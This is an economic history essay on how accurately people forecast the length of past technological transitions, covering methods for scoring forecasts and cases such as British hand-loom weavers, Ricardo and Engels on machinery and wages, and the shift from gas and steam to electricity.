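# How accurately people predicted the length of past technological transitions, and what that suggests for AI

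## What counts as the length of a transition, and how to score a forecast of it

A technological transition is the period in which a new technology replaces an older way of working and the economy adjusts to it. Britain went through one when machines took over spinning and weaving in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Industrial countries went through others when electricity replaced gas light and steam power and when computers took over much clerical work. Politicians, engineers and economists who lived through these changes often predicted in public how long the upheaval would last, and we can now compare many of their forecasts with what happened. People now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), and the older ones give some idea of how large the errors tend to be and whether the forecasts tend to be too long or too short.

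To score a forecast of a transition's length, we first have to define when the transition ends. Suppose an editor wrote in 1850 that machines would "transform the boot trade within twenty years". That transformation could end when a workable machine went on sale, when machines made most boots, when the hand bootmakers had found other work, or when wages in the trade rose. Decades can separate these events, and a forecaster may be right about one and badly wrong about another.

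### Four durations

The time to arrival is the wait until a technology first works well enough to be sold and used in ordinary production. Inventors worked for decades on a mechanical cotton picker before International Harvester began commercial production of one in 1948, according to Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (2008). Arnulf Grübler, a researcher on technological change, reports that major innovations of the past two centuries typically took fifteen to forty years to get from a first demonstration to a first commercial use. One example in his *Time for a Change* (1996) is nuclear power, which took sixteen years to get from Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago to the first commercial electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1958.

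Diffusion is the spread of a technology among those who could use it. Its usual measure is the 10–90 time, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use. For example, machines picked 10% of the American cotton crop in 1951 and 90% about sixteen years later.

Displacement, the loss of particular jobs or trades to the new technology, is timed differently. Its adjustment period lasts until the displaced workers, or those who would have followed them into the trade, find comparable work and pay. *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond's 2023 survey of what economic history can add to debates on automation, reports that hand spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, and that the job losses after it was mechanized lasted at least into the 1830s. Net job totals can hide this period. When British bootmaking mechanized in the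 nineteenth century, the trade lost about 150,000 jobs and gained 142,000, but the people in the old jobs did not move into the new ones.

The payoff lag is the number of years between a technology's wide adoption and a visible rise in productivity or wages. In the late 1980s, many American offices had computers, but economists still could not find a gain in the national productivity figures.

### Measuring diffusion

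Diffusion is the easiest of the four to measure and has the most evidence. The share of users usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The standard formula for this curve, the logistic function, puts the share of eventual use in year *t* at 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − m))), where *m* is the year in which use reaches half its final level and *b* sets the steepness. The 10–90 time, which is how long the share takes to rise from 10% to 90%, is ln 81 / *b*, or about 4.4 / *b*. The rise from 1% to 50% takes ln 99 / *b*, or about 4.6 / *b*. A technology with 1% of its eventual users is therefore about one 10–90 time away from the halfway mark, and its curve still looks almost flat to a forecaster.

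The measured length of a transition depends heavily on the end point chosen. On a logistic curve, the climb from 10% to 25% takes half as long as the climb from 10% to 50%, and a quarter as long as the climb from 10% to 90%. This caused a dispute in 2016, when the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool collected ten cases of fast energy transitions and used 25% of the market as the end point. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* that this choice halved the durations compared with the historical studies he was disputing, which used 50%.

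They also objected to mixing new sales with all the units in use. Once American rules required catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gas, practically every new car had one within a year. It took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one, and twenty years for 98%. Two people forecasting in the first year that most cars would have one in "one year" and "ten years" could both have claimed to be right, depending on whether they counted new cars or all cars on the road.

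### The base rate

A forecaster with no special knowledge of a new technology can still look at how long past ones took. Statisticians call the past cases a reference class and their typical result a base rate. For diffusion, the most useful reference class comes from Grübler's chapter in Nakicenovic and Grübler (1991), *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior*. Grübler gathered 265 cases from the United States since about 1800, including energy sources, vehicles, farm methods, household goods, military equipment and social changes such as the spread of literacy. The mean 10–90 time was 41 years. The most common range was 15 to 30 years, and the extremes were a few years and three centuries. By this standard, the cotton picker's sixteen years were quick but not unusual.

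The standard deviation was 42 years, slightly more than the mean. A few very slow changes pull the average well above the typical case, so "about 41 years" is a poor forecast for any single technology. The mean also depends on who collected the cases. The 117 cases that Grübler and colleagues had studied themselves averaged 57.5 years, so the 148 added from other people's publications must have averaged about 28 years. Grübler attributes the difference to researchers' attention to recent, shorter processes, for which data are easier to find.

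Much of the spread has to do with size. The same chapter gives a ladder of American transport examples:

| What changed | 10–90 time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Diesel replacing steam locomotives | 12 years |
| Treated wood replacing untreated railway ties | 26 years |
| Growth of the railway network | 54 years |
| Growth of all transport networks together | 80 years |

A machine that fits into an existing system spreads faster than a system that needs new tracks, firms and habits. The Soviet figures were close to the American ones for locomotives (13 years) and for all networks together (80 years), although the Soviet economy was planned. The automobile's transition was short or long depending on what is measured. Grübler estimates that cars took 12 years to replace horses on American roads, while the surfaced road network they needed took 64 years.

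Grübler looked for a general speed-up over time and did not find one. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, followed 31 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries and found that adoption lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because an adoption lag is the wait before a country takes up a technology at all, while a 10–90 time is the length of the climb in use afterwards. Fink and colleagues also found that developing economies use the technologies at only 53% of the intensity of advanced ones, so earlier adoption has not meant full use.

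### The timing ratio

The timing ratio is the actual duration divided by the forecast duration, so it is above 1 if the change came later than forecast and below 1 if it came earlier. In an invented example, an engineer says in 1950 that half of a country's bakeries will knead their dough by machine within ten years, and the trade census later shows that they passed the halfway mark in 1975. The timing ratio is 25 / 10 = 2.5. Had the bakeries passed the mark in 1954, it would have been 4 / 10 = 0.4.

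Averaging ratios directly gives too much weight to late events, because a late event can raise the ratio without limit, while an early one can only lower it towards zero. Ratios of 2.5 and 0.4 are proportionally equal errors in opposite directions, since 0.4 is 1 divided by 2.5. Their ordinary average is 1.45, which would suggest that the two forecasters together expected things much too soon. Averaging the logarithms instead corrects this. The natural logarithms of 2.5 and 0.4 are 0.92 and −0.92, which average to zero, and zero converts back to a ratio of 1.

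The more familiar percentage error has a worse fault, which is that it favours forecasters who habitually predict too short a time. A forecaster who says 10 years when the truth is 25 is off by 60%, while one who says 25 when the truth is 10 is off by 150%, though both are wrong by the same factor. An underestimate can never be off by more than 100%. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that the most common percentage measure in business systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low, and that the logarithm of the ratio avoids this bias. Tofallis divides the prediction by the outcome, the inverse of the timing ratio, which changes only the sign of the logarithm. For a group of forecasts, a review from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, recommends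 measuring bias by the median, or middle value, of these logarithms, which one wildly wrong forecast barely changes.

A score should give the error in years as well as the ratio, because the ratio leaves out the absolute size of the error. If one transition is forecast to take one year and takes three, and another is forecast to take twenty and takes sixty, both have a ratio of 3. A worker could wait out the two-year delay but might not live to see the end of the forty-year one.

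Some forecast events have still not happened. If someone said in 2006 that a change would come within ten years and it has not come by 2026, the timing ratio is greater than 2. This is only a lower bound. It rises each year the event doesn't happen, but we can't use it to distinguish a late event from one that will never come. Leaving such forecasts out is a mistake because it removes the worst cases of lateness. Suppose five forecasts have ratios of 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, more than 2 and more than 3. The median is 1.5, whatever the last two turn out to be. Without them it drops to 1.2, which makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

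### Traps in the evidence

A biased sample of forecasts gives a misleading picture of accuracy, however carefully the forecasts are scored. People repeat a famous person's failed prediction for generations because it is funny, but rarely repeat a dull estimate that turned out about right, so anyone who collects old forecasts from books of quotations will conclude that forecasters are hopeless. Studies that score many forecasts at once largely avoid this problem. Samples of technologies can also be biased, because failures are left out. Grübler remarks that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of failures. For example, nineteenth-century Americans registered more than a thousand patents for devices to catch the sparks from wood-burning locomotives, and none of them solved the problem. The 265 cases include only things that spread, so they show how long diffusion takes when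 it happens, but not how likely it is to happen.

Vague wording is harder to deal with because it leaves no clear point at which a forecast fails. *The history and politics of energy transitions*, a working paper from a United Nations university institute, cites a definition under which a transition ends when the new energy source has a "substantial share" of the market. Readers could take that to mean 20% or 80%, depending on whether they want the forecast to succeed. A forecast with a numerical threshold can still be ambiguous about what it measures. By 2009 about 90% of the new cars sold in Brazil could run on either petrol or ethanol, yet in 2010 such cars made up only 40% of those registered. A forecast that "most cars" would be of this kind by 2010 was right for new sales but wrong for all registered cars. The best protection is to choose the measure and the threshold, based on the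 forecaster's own words, before looking up the result.

Warnings are hard to score because people may act on them. William Lee built a frame for knitting stockings in 1589 and asked the English crown for a patent. According to a much-repeated story, Elizabeth I refused because the machine would make beggars of her subjects. If a courtier had warned her that the hand knitters would be ruined by a certain date, the forecast would now look like a failure, even if the warning had led her to refuse. Later resistance may have had similar effects. Schneider and Vipond think that machine-breaking delayed or limited new machinery in some parts of England, and they describe dockworkers' unions that held off layoffs for decades after the shipping container came in. They add that researchers have rarely studied how much resistance changed the pace of adoption. So a high timing ratio on a warning of job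 losses may mean that the forecaster misjudged the technology, or that a government, a union or an employer stepped in. Telling which happened requires the history of the case, and sometimes even that is not enough.

### The choice of cases

The forecasts come from seven historical cases. Each forecast either states its date or can be dated from a speech, hearing or publication. The date matters because scoring requires dividing by a length of time, which can't be calculated without a starting year. Each forecast also comes from a named person or official body, which rules out loose claims that "everyone thought" something at the time. In each case, someone measured the outcome in wages, employment, output or the share of work done by machine.

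These conditions deal with most of the vagueness but do little about the selection problem. Forecasts with a name and a date survive mainly because their authors were prominent or their subject was controversial, and the cases come mostly from Britain and the United States, where the records are good. Seven cases picked this way can show what kinds of mistake forecasters made and whether the same mistakes recur, but not how often forecasters in general were wrong.

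## Hand-loom weavers and British wages, 1811 to 1860

The machines that replaced hand spinning in Britain at first made hand weavers richer, because the mills turned out more yarn than the weavers could use and employers competed for anyone who could work a loom. Sydney Chapman, in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904), dates the best years from 1788 to about 1800, when muslin weavers, according to evidence given to Parliament in 1834, "brought home their work in top boots and ruffled shirts". By then Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, had patented a power-driven loom. Over the following seventy years power looms took over the cotton trade, and the hand weavers became the best-known victims of mechanization in British history.

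Hand-loom weavers are unusually well documented. A parliamentary committee on emigration took evidence about them in 1826–27, a select committee on their trade followed in 1834–35, and a royal commission studied them from 1837 to 1841. Members and witnesses said whether they expected the trade to recover, and their statements are dated.

### Pay fell before the power loom spread

Many hand-loom weavers had already lost much of their income by 1813, when the whole United Kingdom had only 2,400 power looms. Chapman reprints parliamentary figures for one large group, in shillings (s.) and pence (d., twelve to the shilling). Work that paid them 26s. 8d. around 1800 paid 14s. 7d. in the years 1811 to 1818, a fall of 45%. About 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, and William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* points out that machinery could not explain their distress because the power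 loom had hardly begun to spread. Most short accounts blame the machine for the weavers' poverty, which only partly fits these dates. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), for example, describes weavers who gained from cheap yarn and then lost out once factory looms became dominant.

In Bolton, the pay for weaving a piece of cloth fell from 29s. in 1797 to 5s. 6d. in 1834, even though power looms were still of little use for the kinds of cloth made there. In 1834 the town had 7,000 to 8,000 hand-loom weavers and only 733 people working power looms.

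The other cause was the number of people who took up weaving. Anyone could learn to weave coarse cloth quickly, and the high pay of the 1790s drew people in. Cunningham quotes a contemporary explanation that mill owners with spare yarn found labourers who had always earned less than weavers and would therefore work at an "inferior price". Irish immigrants added to the competition in the west of Scotland. Overcrowding and the power loom both pushed pay down, but contemporaries who tried to judge how long the distress would last often considered only one of them.

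### What contemporaries expected

Most economists of the time thought that a machine could cause only temporary unemployment. If a new machine lets half the stocking makers produce all the stockings people want, the capital that paid the other half still exists, and its owner will hire them to make something else to earn a profit. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, held this view until about 1820 and described the harm to workers as a "portion of inconvenience" while labour and capital moved to other industries. Economists who held this view rarely said how long the move would take. John Maynard Keynes restated their argument in 1930 when he called technological unemployment a temporary phase.

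Manufacturers disagreed about whether the power loom had much of a future. In an 1819 paper on the rise of the cotton trade, John Kennedy wrote that one person could mind only two power looms, and that it was "still problematical" whether the labour they saved was worth the cost of the power and machinery. An 1823 account reprinted in the Modern History Sourcebook called the rising number of steam looms "a certain proof of their superiority".

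*The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, from the second report of Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration in 1827, accepts much of the economists' argument. The committee agreed that every labour-saving invention hurt some people for a while, and it recalled that the cotton trade had for some time grown fast enough to absorb nearly all the workers who lost their places. But it considered this case different because the change was very large and had come while most other trades were full, so the weavers had no other work to move to. The committee and the Manufacturers' Relief Committee, a charity for distressed workers, saw "little hope that any revival of trade" would bring the weavers' employment back. The charity offered £25,000 towards shipping weavers to North America if others would provide £50,000 more. The total would have moved about 1,200 families, or 6,000 to 7,000 people, at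 a time when Britain had some 240,000 hand looms.

The select committee of 1834–35 heard from people who wanted to keep the trade alive. John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and member of Parliament, pressed for a legal minimum wage, which weavers and many of their employers had supported in 1808. He told the committee that many weavers dressed in rags, slept on straw and worked up to sixteen hours a day. Nobody on that side gave a date for the trade's end, and a minimum wage would have made little sense to anyone who expected it to end soon.

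The royal commissioners were more cautious about how fast the machine would spread, writing that improvements such as the power loom "are of slow introduction". Cunningham reports that in 1840 people still doubted that anyone would ever invent a machine for fabrics that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. W. E. Hickson, one of the commission's investigators, visited a mill with 620 power looms in a single room and was then surprised to find that the country had almost as many cotton hand looms as ever. His explanation was that the power loom had created a new market for its cheap cloth and left the old one nearly untouched.

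### What happened to the looms and the weavers

Historians usually take the number of weavers from George Henry Wood, a statistician who published a history of wages in the cotton trade in 1910. Nobody counted the weavers every year, so his figures are estimates. The numbers of power looms come from Chapman, except the 1850 figure, which comes from Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom*. The last column uses the parliamentary payment series, which stops in 1834.

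| Year | Cotton power looms | Hand-loom weavers | Power looms as a share of all looms | Payment for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1800 | almost none | – | – | 26s. 8d. |
| 1820 | 14,000 | 240,000 | 6% | 8s. 9d. |
| 1829–30 | 55,500 | 240,000 | 19% | 6s. 4d. |
| 1835 | 116,801 | 188,000 | 38% | 5s. 6d. (1832–34) |
| 1840 | – | 123,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 250,000 | 43,000 | 85% | – |
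| 1860 | – | 10,000 | – | – |

The share column is based on one hand loom per weaver. On that basis, power looms passed 10% of all looms in about 1824 and 90% by 1855 at the latest, so the rise from 10% to 90% took around thirty years. That is at the slow end of the 15 to 30 years that Grübler found most common. Counting cloth instead of looms would put both dates earlier, because a power loom wove faster than a hand loom.

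Hickson's report and Wood's estimate give conflicting numbers of hand-loom weavers for 1840. Hickson relied on what people in the trade told him, and Wood made his estimate seventy years later. Both sources show that the number was still very large around 1830, and by 1860 the trade had nearly gone. If Hickson was right, the number of weavers fell even faster after 1840 than Wood thought.

Most of the fall in pay came early. The payment fell by two thirds between about 1800 and the early 1820s, while hand looms still outnumbered power looms by about seventeen to one. Falling food prices after the Napoleonic Wars offset a little of the loss. The payment would have bought 281 pounds of provisions around 1800 and 83 pounds in 1832–34, a fall of about 70%, compared with 79% in cash. The choice of starting year matters because 1800 was close to the best moment the trade ever had, though it was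 not an isolated peak. The World Socialist Movement's *Working-class "Progress" in Lancashire* quotes Wood's figures for 1806, which put earnings at Bolton at 21s. or 22s. for various kinds of work.

Wages varied widely around the average. The commissioners of 1839 found that weavers whose cloth required both strength and skill, or unusual skill, still earned 20s. to 28s. a week. The worst-paid earned 5s. or 6s., and most of the rest earned up to about 10s.

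The emigration committee of 1827 expected that the weavers' employment would not recover, but at first it did. The number of hand looms probably rose during the 1820s, and in 1835 Fielden, who was describing the weavers' misery and had no reason to play it down, said that most of them had full employment. Their pay did not recover, however, and the 5s. 6d. they were paid in 1832–34 was less than they had earned while the committee was sitting. The forecast was therefore wrong about work for the next few years, but it would have been permanently right about earning a living from weaving.

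Neither the committee nor the economists who called such distress temporary named a year, so we cannot give either a timing ratio. The weavers' distress lasted from the first years of the century until the trade had nearly vanished in the 1850s, longer than most working lives.

The doubters of 1840 were right for a time about fancy cloth, but they treated what the power loom could not yet do as a lasting limit. Chapman reports that the power loom was only beginning to take over the finest muslins in the 1830s, and that hand weaving of some goods continued well past 1850. Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60* finds small firms in the town giving out work to hand-loom weavers into the 1850s. But the factory inspector Leonard Horner reported in 1845 that the number of power looms in his district had more than doubled in ten years, and if Wood's figures are right,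 more than nine in ten of the hand-loom weavers at work in 1840 had left the trade or died within twenty years.

### Why the trade took so long to disappear

The early power loom was a poor machine. Cartwright spent a fortune trying to make it pay, and a factory near Glasgow with all the latest improvements lost money for many years. The lengthwise threads had to be stiffened with paste, and on the early looms weavers had to stop the machine repeatedly to do it. In 1803 and 1804, William Radcliffe and his partner patented a way to paste the threads before weaving. Even then, the loom kept running when a thread broke, which spoiled the cloth unless someone was watching. Because inventors removed these faults one at a time, Kennedy could reasonably doubt the machine more than thirty years after Cartwright's patents.

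Low pay also kept hand looms in use. An employer who could get cloth woven at home for a few shillings a week had little reason to buy machines and pay for coal. J. C. Symons, another of the commission's investigators, reported that the power loom could already make many fabrics that were still woven by hand only because of the "exceedingly low rate of wages". The power loom was helping to make weavers poor, and their poverty in turn slowed its spread, so its slow spread was not a good sign for them.

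The weavers were also slow to leave. Many valued working at home and setting their own hours, and Cunningham thinks this independence kept them at the loom even when other work paid better. Factory owners did not want most of them. The first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, helped by children, and men entered the weaving sheds in large numbers only some years later. Some villages switched to weaving linen, but Chapman mentions weavers who could not afford to spend a few days learning the new work or 20s. refitting the loom.

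Hickson thought that by 1840 the young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He most pitied the old, who had stayed on in hope of better times and now, with failing eyes and hands, could earn only a pittance. The length of the adjustment therefore depended on a weaver's age. It may have ended within a decade or two for weavers' sons, but for many of the weavers themselves it lasted until they died.

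### Ricardo changes his mind

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, withdrawing his earlier view that machines always help workers in the end, with little harm along the way. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think he probably changed his mind because of what was happening in textiles. The MIT Stone Center's summary of their work makes the stronger claim that he had seen the weavers' decline first-hand. But Ricardo does not mention hand-loom weavers in the chapter and argues entirely from an invented example.

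In Ricardo's example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 spent each year on wages. In a normal year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit, which is 10% of the capital, and has £13,000 left to pay wages the following year. Ricardo calls the £15,000 the gross produce and the £2,000 the net produce.

One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The capitalist takes the usual £2,000 for personal spending, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. The capitalist's wealth is still £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in hand. But the sum available for wages has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500, or by 58%. From then on the machine and a smaller workforce produce £7,500 of goods a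 year, enough to replace the wages and pay the same £2,000 profit. The capitalist is therefore no worse off, although more than half the workers have lost their jobs.

Ricardo concluded that the working-class belief that machinery often hurt workers "is not founded on prejudice and error". His example overturns the earlier argument because that argument assumed the capital that had paid the workers would still be available to hire them, and in his example part of that capital has gone into a machine.

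He then described how workers recover. Machines make goods cheaper, so the capitalist can live as well as before on less than £2,000 and save the rest. The savings become new capital, and part of it pays wages. Ricardo thought these yearly savings "must soon create a fund" larger than the one the workers had lost. He did not say what "soon" meant, and his numbers allow very different answers. The wage fund has lost £7,500. If the capitalist spent all his savings on hiring, the gap would close in five years at £1,500 a year, or in fifteen at £500 a year, somewhat less if we count the profit on the new capital.

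Ricardo also wrote that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, whereas real inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings rather than capital already paying wages. He opposed any attempt to discourage machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ no one in Britain. His chapter therefore makes a strong case that displacement can do real harm, but it is little help in estimating how long the harm lasts.

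### Engels predicts a revolution

Friedrich Engels gave dates for his predictions in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, published in German in 1845, when he was twenty-four. He was a German socialist who had spent twenty-one months in England in the early 1840s. Trade crises had occurred roughly every five years since 1825, and he expected that pattern to continue. The next crisis, in 1846 or 1847, would probably bring the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept bread expensive. It would also bring the enactment of the People's Charter, whose six democratic demands included votes for all men and a secret ballot. By the following crisis, in 1852 or 1853, the English would have had enough, and a revolution bloodier than any before it would follow unless the middle class changed its ways, which he did not expect. He also thought it inevitable that English manufacturing would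 lose to foreign competitors, above all the Americans, within twenty years if conditions did not change.

| Engels's forecast in 1845 | What happened | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis in 1846 or 1847 | Crash of 1847 | about 1 |
| Repeal of the Corn Laws with that crisis | 1846 | about 1 |
| The People's Charter with that crisis | Two of its six demands were law by 1885; annual elections never came | more than 90 for the whole Charter |
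| The next crisis in 1852 or 1853 | 1857 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Revolution by that crisis | None by 2026 | more than 22 |
| English industry beaten within twenty years | Under way by 1892, by Engels's own account | about 2.3 |

The median ratio of the six is about 2, but it is little guide to Engels's accuracy on the most important forecast, the revolution. His forecasts of the trade crises and the repeal were short-term guesses about things already in motion, and he qualified some of them with "probably". He said he could infer the revolution "with the greatest certainty", and added that "Prophecy is nowhere so easy as in England". This was his most confident forecast and also his most mistaken. The ratio for the Charter is large partly because he forecast a wait of only one or two years, which makes a delay of forty years large in proportion.

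Engels left these passages in the English edition, and in his 1892 preface he blamed them on "youthful ardour". He said it was surprising how many of his predictions had come true, citing American competition, which he had foreseen "though in too short a period". He corrected the interval between major crises from five years to ten. He admitted that factory workers and members of the large trade unions had been better off since 1848, but repeated a judgement from an 1885 article that the misery of the great mass of workers was as great as ever.

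The Spectator's *A Communistic Prophet*, a review from September 1892, quoted Engels's forecast for 1852–53 and suggested that his book should have been called "The Vanity of Prophesying". It argued that wages had probably never risen so much in so short a time as they had since the repeal of the Corn Laws. Engels had expected repeal to raise wages a little and the gain to vanish within a few years. The review was hostile, but later evidence on wages mostly supports it.

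### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) named the long stagnation in British wages after Engels because he thought Engels had described it correctly. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

| Period | Growth in output per worker, a year | Growth in real wage, a year |
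|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause through investment. New machines and growing towns needed a great deal of capital, and machines and workers could not easily replace each other. Capital therefore became scarce, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of these profits, and by about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology. From then on, wages rose along with output. The recovery took decades and resembled the one Ricardo had sketched, in which savings from profits restore the demand for labour.

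Other historians dispute both the size of the pause and its cause. Allen's wage series is based on Charles Feinstein's earnings figures. Gregory Clark built a different price index and concluded that workers had gained more than their share of growth. Allen replies that some of Clark's price data are better than Feinstein's and some are worse, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that Clark's own index also shows a pause, though a smaller one.

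Later output figures have narrowed the gap further. Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy. But he finds that workers' share of national income changed little, because wages measured against the prices of the goods they produced kept pace with productivity. The two measures differ because prices changed at different rates. If bread becomes more expensive relative to cloth, a weaver's wage can be worth as much cloth as before and still buy less food. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, draws on an earlier version of his work, in which wages rose by 12% and output per worker by 16% between 1770 and 1820. ITIF takes this as evidence against the idea that machines kept workers poor for half a century, since productivity itself had grown so slowly. That period is shorter than Allen's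 and ends before most of the power looms were built, so the two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to.

The cause of the wage stagnation is less certain than the stagnation itself. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute it to rapid population growth, which put downward pressure on wages. Allen's simulation partly supports this, because the stagnation disappeared when he removed population growth from his model. But he does not think population growth can be the full explanation, because the population grew just as quickly after 1860 and wages still rose.

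Engels's main forecast was still wrong, because real wages rise in the second half of the century in all of these accounts. His mistake was one of timing. When he arrived in England, real wages had been flat or nearly flat for as long as most people could remember, and the country was coming out of a slump that had ended in the strikes and riots of 1842. He assumed that the trend would continue until workers refused to bear it. On Allen's figures, wages had already begun to rise slowly in the 1830s or 1840s. The turn can't be dated more closely because Allen's output figures rest on estimates for a few benchmark years, including 1831 and 1860, with the years between filled in. An observer in Manchester in 1844 had no wage index and would have found it hard to tell a few years of slow improvement from an ordinary recovery in trade.

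## Electric light and electric power, 1878 to 1935

When Thomas Edison announced in October 1878 that he had solved the problem of electric light, investors in British gas companies had to decide quickly how long gas lighting would last. Gas lit the streets and many homes in British cities, and people considered gas shares one of the safest investments. Electric light existed mainly as the arc lamp, a discharge between two carbon rods that suited a public square or a lighthouse but was too glaring for a living room. Inventors were trying to "subdivide" electric light, which meant running many small lamps from one generator. Edison, already famous for his phonograph, said he could now do this with any number of lamps.

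### Gas against electric light

On 7 October George Edward Gouraud, Edison's representative in London, telegraphed him about a "Panic in gas shares". Gouraud also asked for a statement he could publish to keep people from buying a rival system until Edison's was ready to see. Edison's side therefore had a commercial reason to make the new lamp sound close to ready.

On 12 October The Spectator reported that many gas shares had fallen by 5% to 10%. It saw little reason to doubt that a revolution in lighting was coming, but warned that this would take "at least two years to complete". In a longer article in the same issue, the writer was surprised that the shares had not fallen by half, but doubted the reported price, one twentieth of the cost of gas, and thought that laying insulated wires underground would be expensive.

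The two-year forecast is one of the few from the episode with a number in it, but it is hard to score because "at least" makes two years a minimum, which no delay could prove wrong. If we read it as an estimate of about two years, the timing ratio depends on the end point. Edison's first commercial power station began supplying a small part of Manhattan in September 1882, four years after the announcement, which gives a ratio of about 2. In May 1889 The Spectator was still discussing which companies should supply London. About a third of British homes had electricity in 1931 and about two thirds in 1938, so the halfway mark fell in the mid-1930s, which gives a ratio of about 28 for homes.

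After the panic, gas shares recovered their old value when the new light was slow to appear, according to *Heroes of the Telegraph*, a popular history. The bookseller Ptak (2008) quotes a writer of the time named Stone, who thought the public had first expected far too much of electric light and had then swung to "what is probably an equally unjust depreciation". In February 1879, eight months before Edison had a working lamp, William Preece, one of Britain's leading electricians, argued from mathematics that subdividing the light was "an absolute ignis fatuus", an illusion.

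Edison solved this with a very thin carbon filament. Halving the thickness of a carbon burner quadruples its electrical resistance and halves the surface that gives off heat. Together these changes cut the copper needed in the supply wires to an eighth, and copper was a large part of the cost of lighting a district. Preece had treated a limit of the existing lamps as a law of nature, much as people in 1840 treated the power loom's trouble with fancy cloth as permanent.

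Parliament had to make rules for electric lighting before Edison had a working lamp. Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records that public bodies had brought 35 bills in the 1879 session seeking powers to use electric light. The House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* came out that June, under the chairmanship of the chemist Lyon Playfair. According to Hansard, the committee was instructed to consider whether town councils should adopt electric lighting and whether gas companies should be allowed to supply it. Its instructions did not include estimating how soon electric light would replace gas. A month after the report, a member of Parliament quoted its conclusion that gas companies had "no special claims" to distribute the new light. That conclusion contains no date either, so neither it nor the instructions can be used to judge how well people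 predicted the pace of the transition.

Gas shares fell again, by nearly 10% in a week, when reports of Edison's carbon lamp reached London at the end of 1879. The trade journal The Engineer called the idea that anyone could make such a lamp for a shilling "simply preposterous". *Mr. Edison's New Achievement*, published in The Spectator in January 1880, predicted that the gas companies would cut their costs, sell more gas for heating and perhaps remain competitive in lighting. Edison had already written in his notebooks that electric competition would push gas out of lighting and into heating. Neither forecast had a date, but gas did become mainly a fuel for heating and cooking.

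The change took so long partly because gas lighting improved. In 1885 the Austrian chemist Carl Auer von Welsbach patented the gas mantle, a fabric mesh soaked in metal salts. The fabric burns away and leaves an ash that glows white in a gas flame. An improved mixture of thorium and cerium, from 1891, gave several times as much light as a bare flame using the same amount of gas. This let councils postpone the switch to electric light. According to the *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St James's, Westminster*, one London parish in the late nineteenth century tried mantles on three lamps and bigger burners on eight others in Regent Street before it would decide on electric light. More than a thousand gas lamps still lit London streets in the 2020s.

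A forecaster in 1878 who assumed that gas lighting would not improve would have expected it to disappear much sooner than it did. Investors' forecasts are harder to judge, because a share price combines their guesses about whether the new light would work, when it would spread and who would profit. We cannot tell from a 10% fall which of these worried them.

### How fast motors replaced steam

Factories are easier to measure because the American census counted their horsepower. American manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces what followed using census figures and the technical press. The table compares Devine's shares with shares calculated from the horsepower figures in *Power in manufacturing*, which Atack and Bateman compiled for a volume of historical statistics.

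| Year | Electric share of factory power, Devine | Electric share, from Atack and Bateman |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 5% |
| 1904 | – | 12% |
| 1909 | 25% | 25% |
| 1914 | – | 39% |
| 1919 | 53% | 55% |
| 1925 | – | 73% |
| 1929 | 78% | 82% |

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) gives a similar rise, from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930. In Atack and Bateman's figures, motors passed 10% in about 1903 and 50% in about 1917. On a logistic curve, that implies a rise from 10% to 90% in about thirty years, roughly as long as the power loom took.

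Engineers argued about this change throughout. In 1891, when motors supplied well under 1% of factory power, Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power. He thought steam was still cheaper in large plants, unless electricity could bring in cheap power from a distance. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines, and an 1895 paper called the idea of a motor on every tool "the extreme view".

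By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to take over nearly all large tools eventually. The engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that they "will soon be adopted for even very small machines". He recalled that, not long before, many people had hesitated to say that the electric motor was here to stay.

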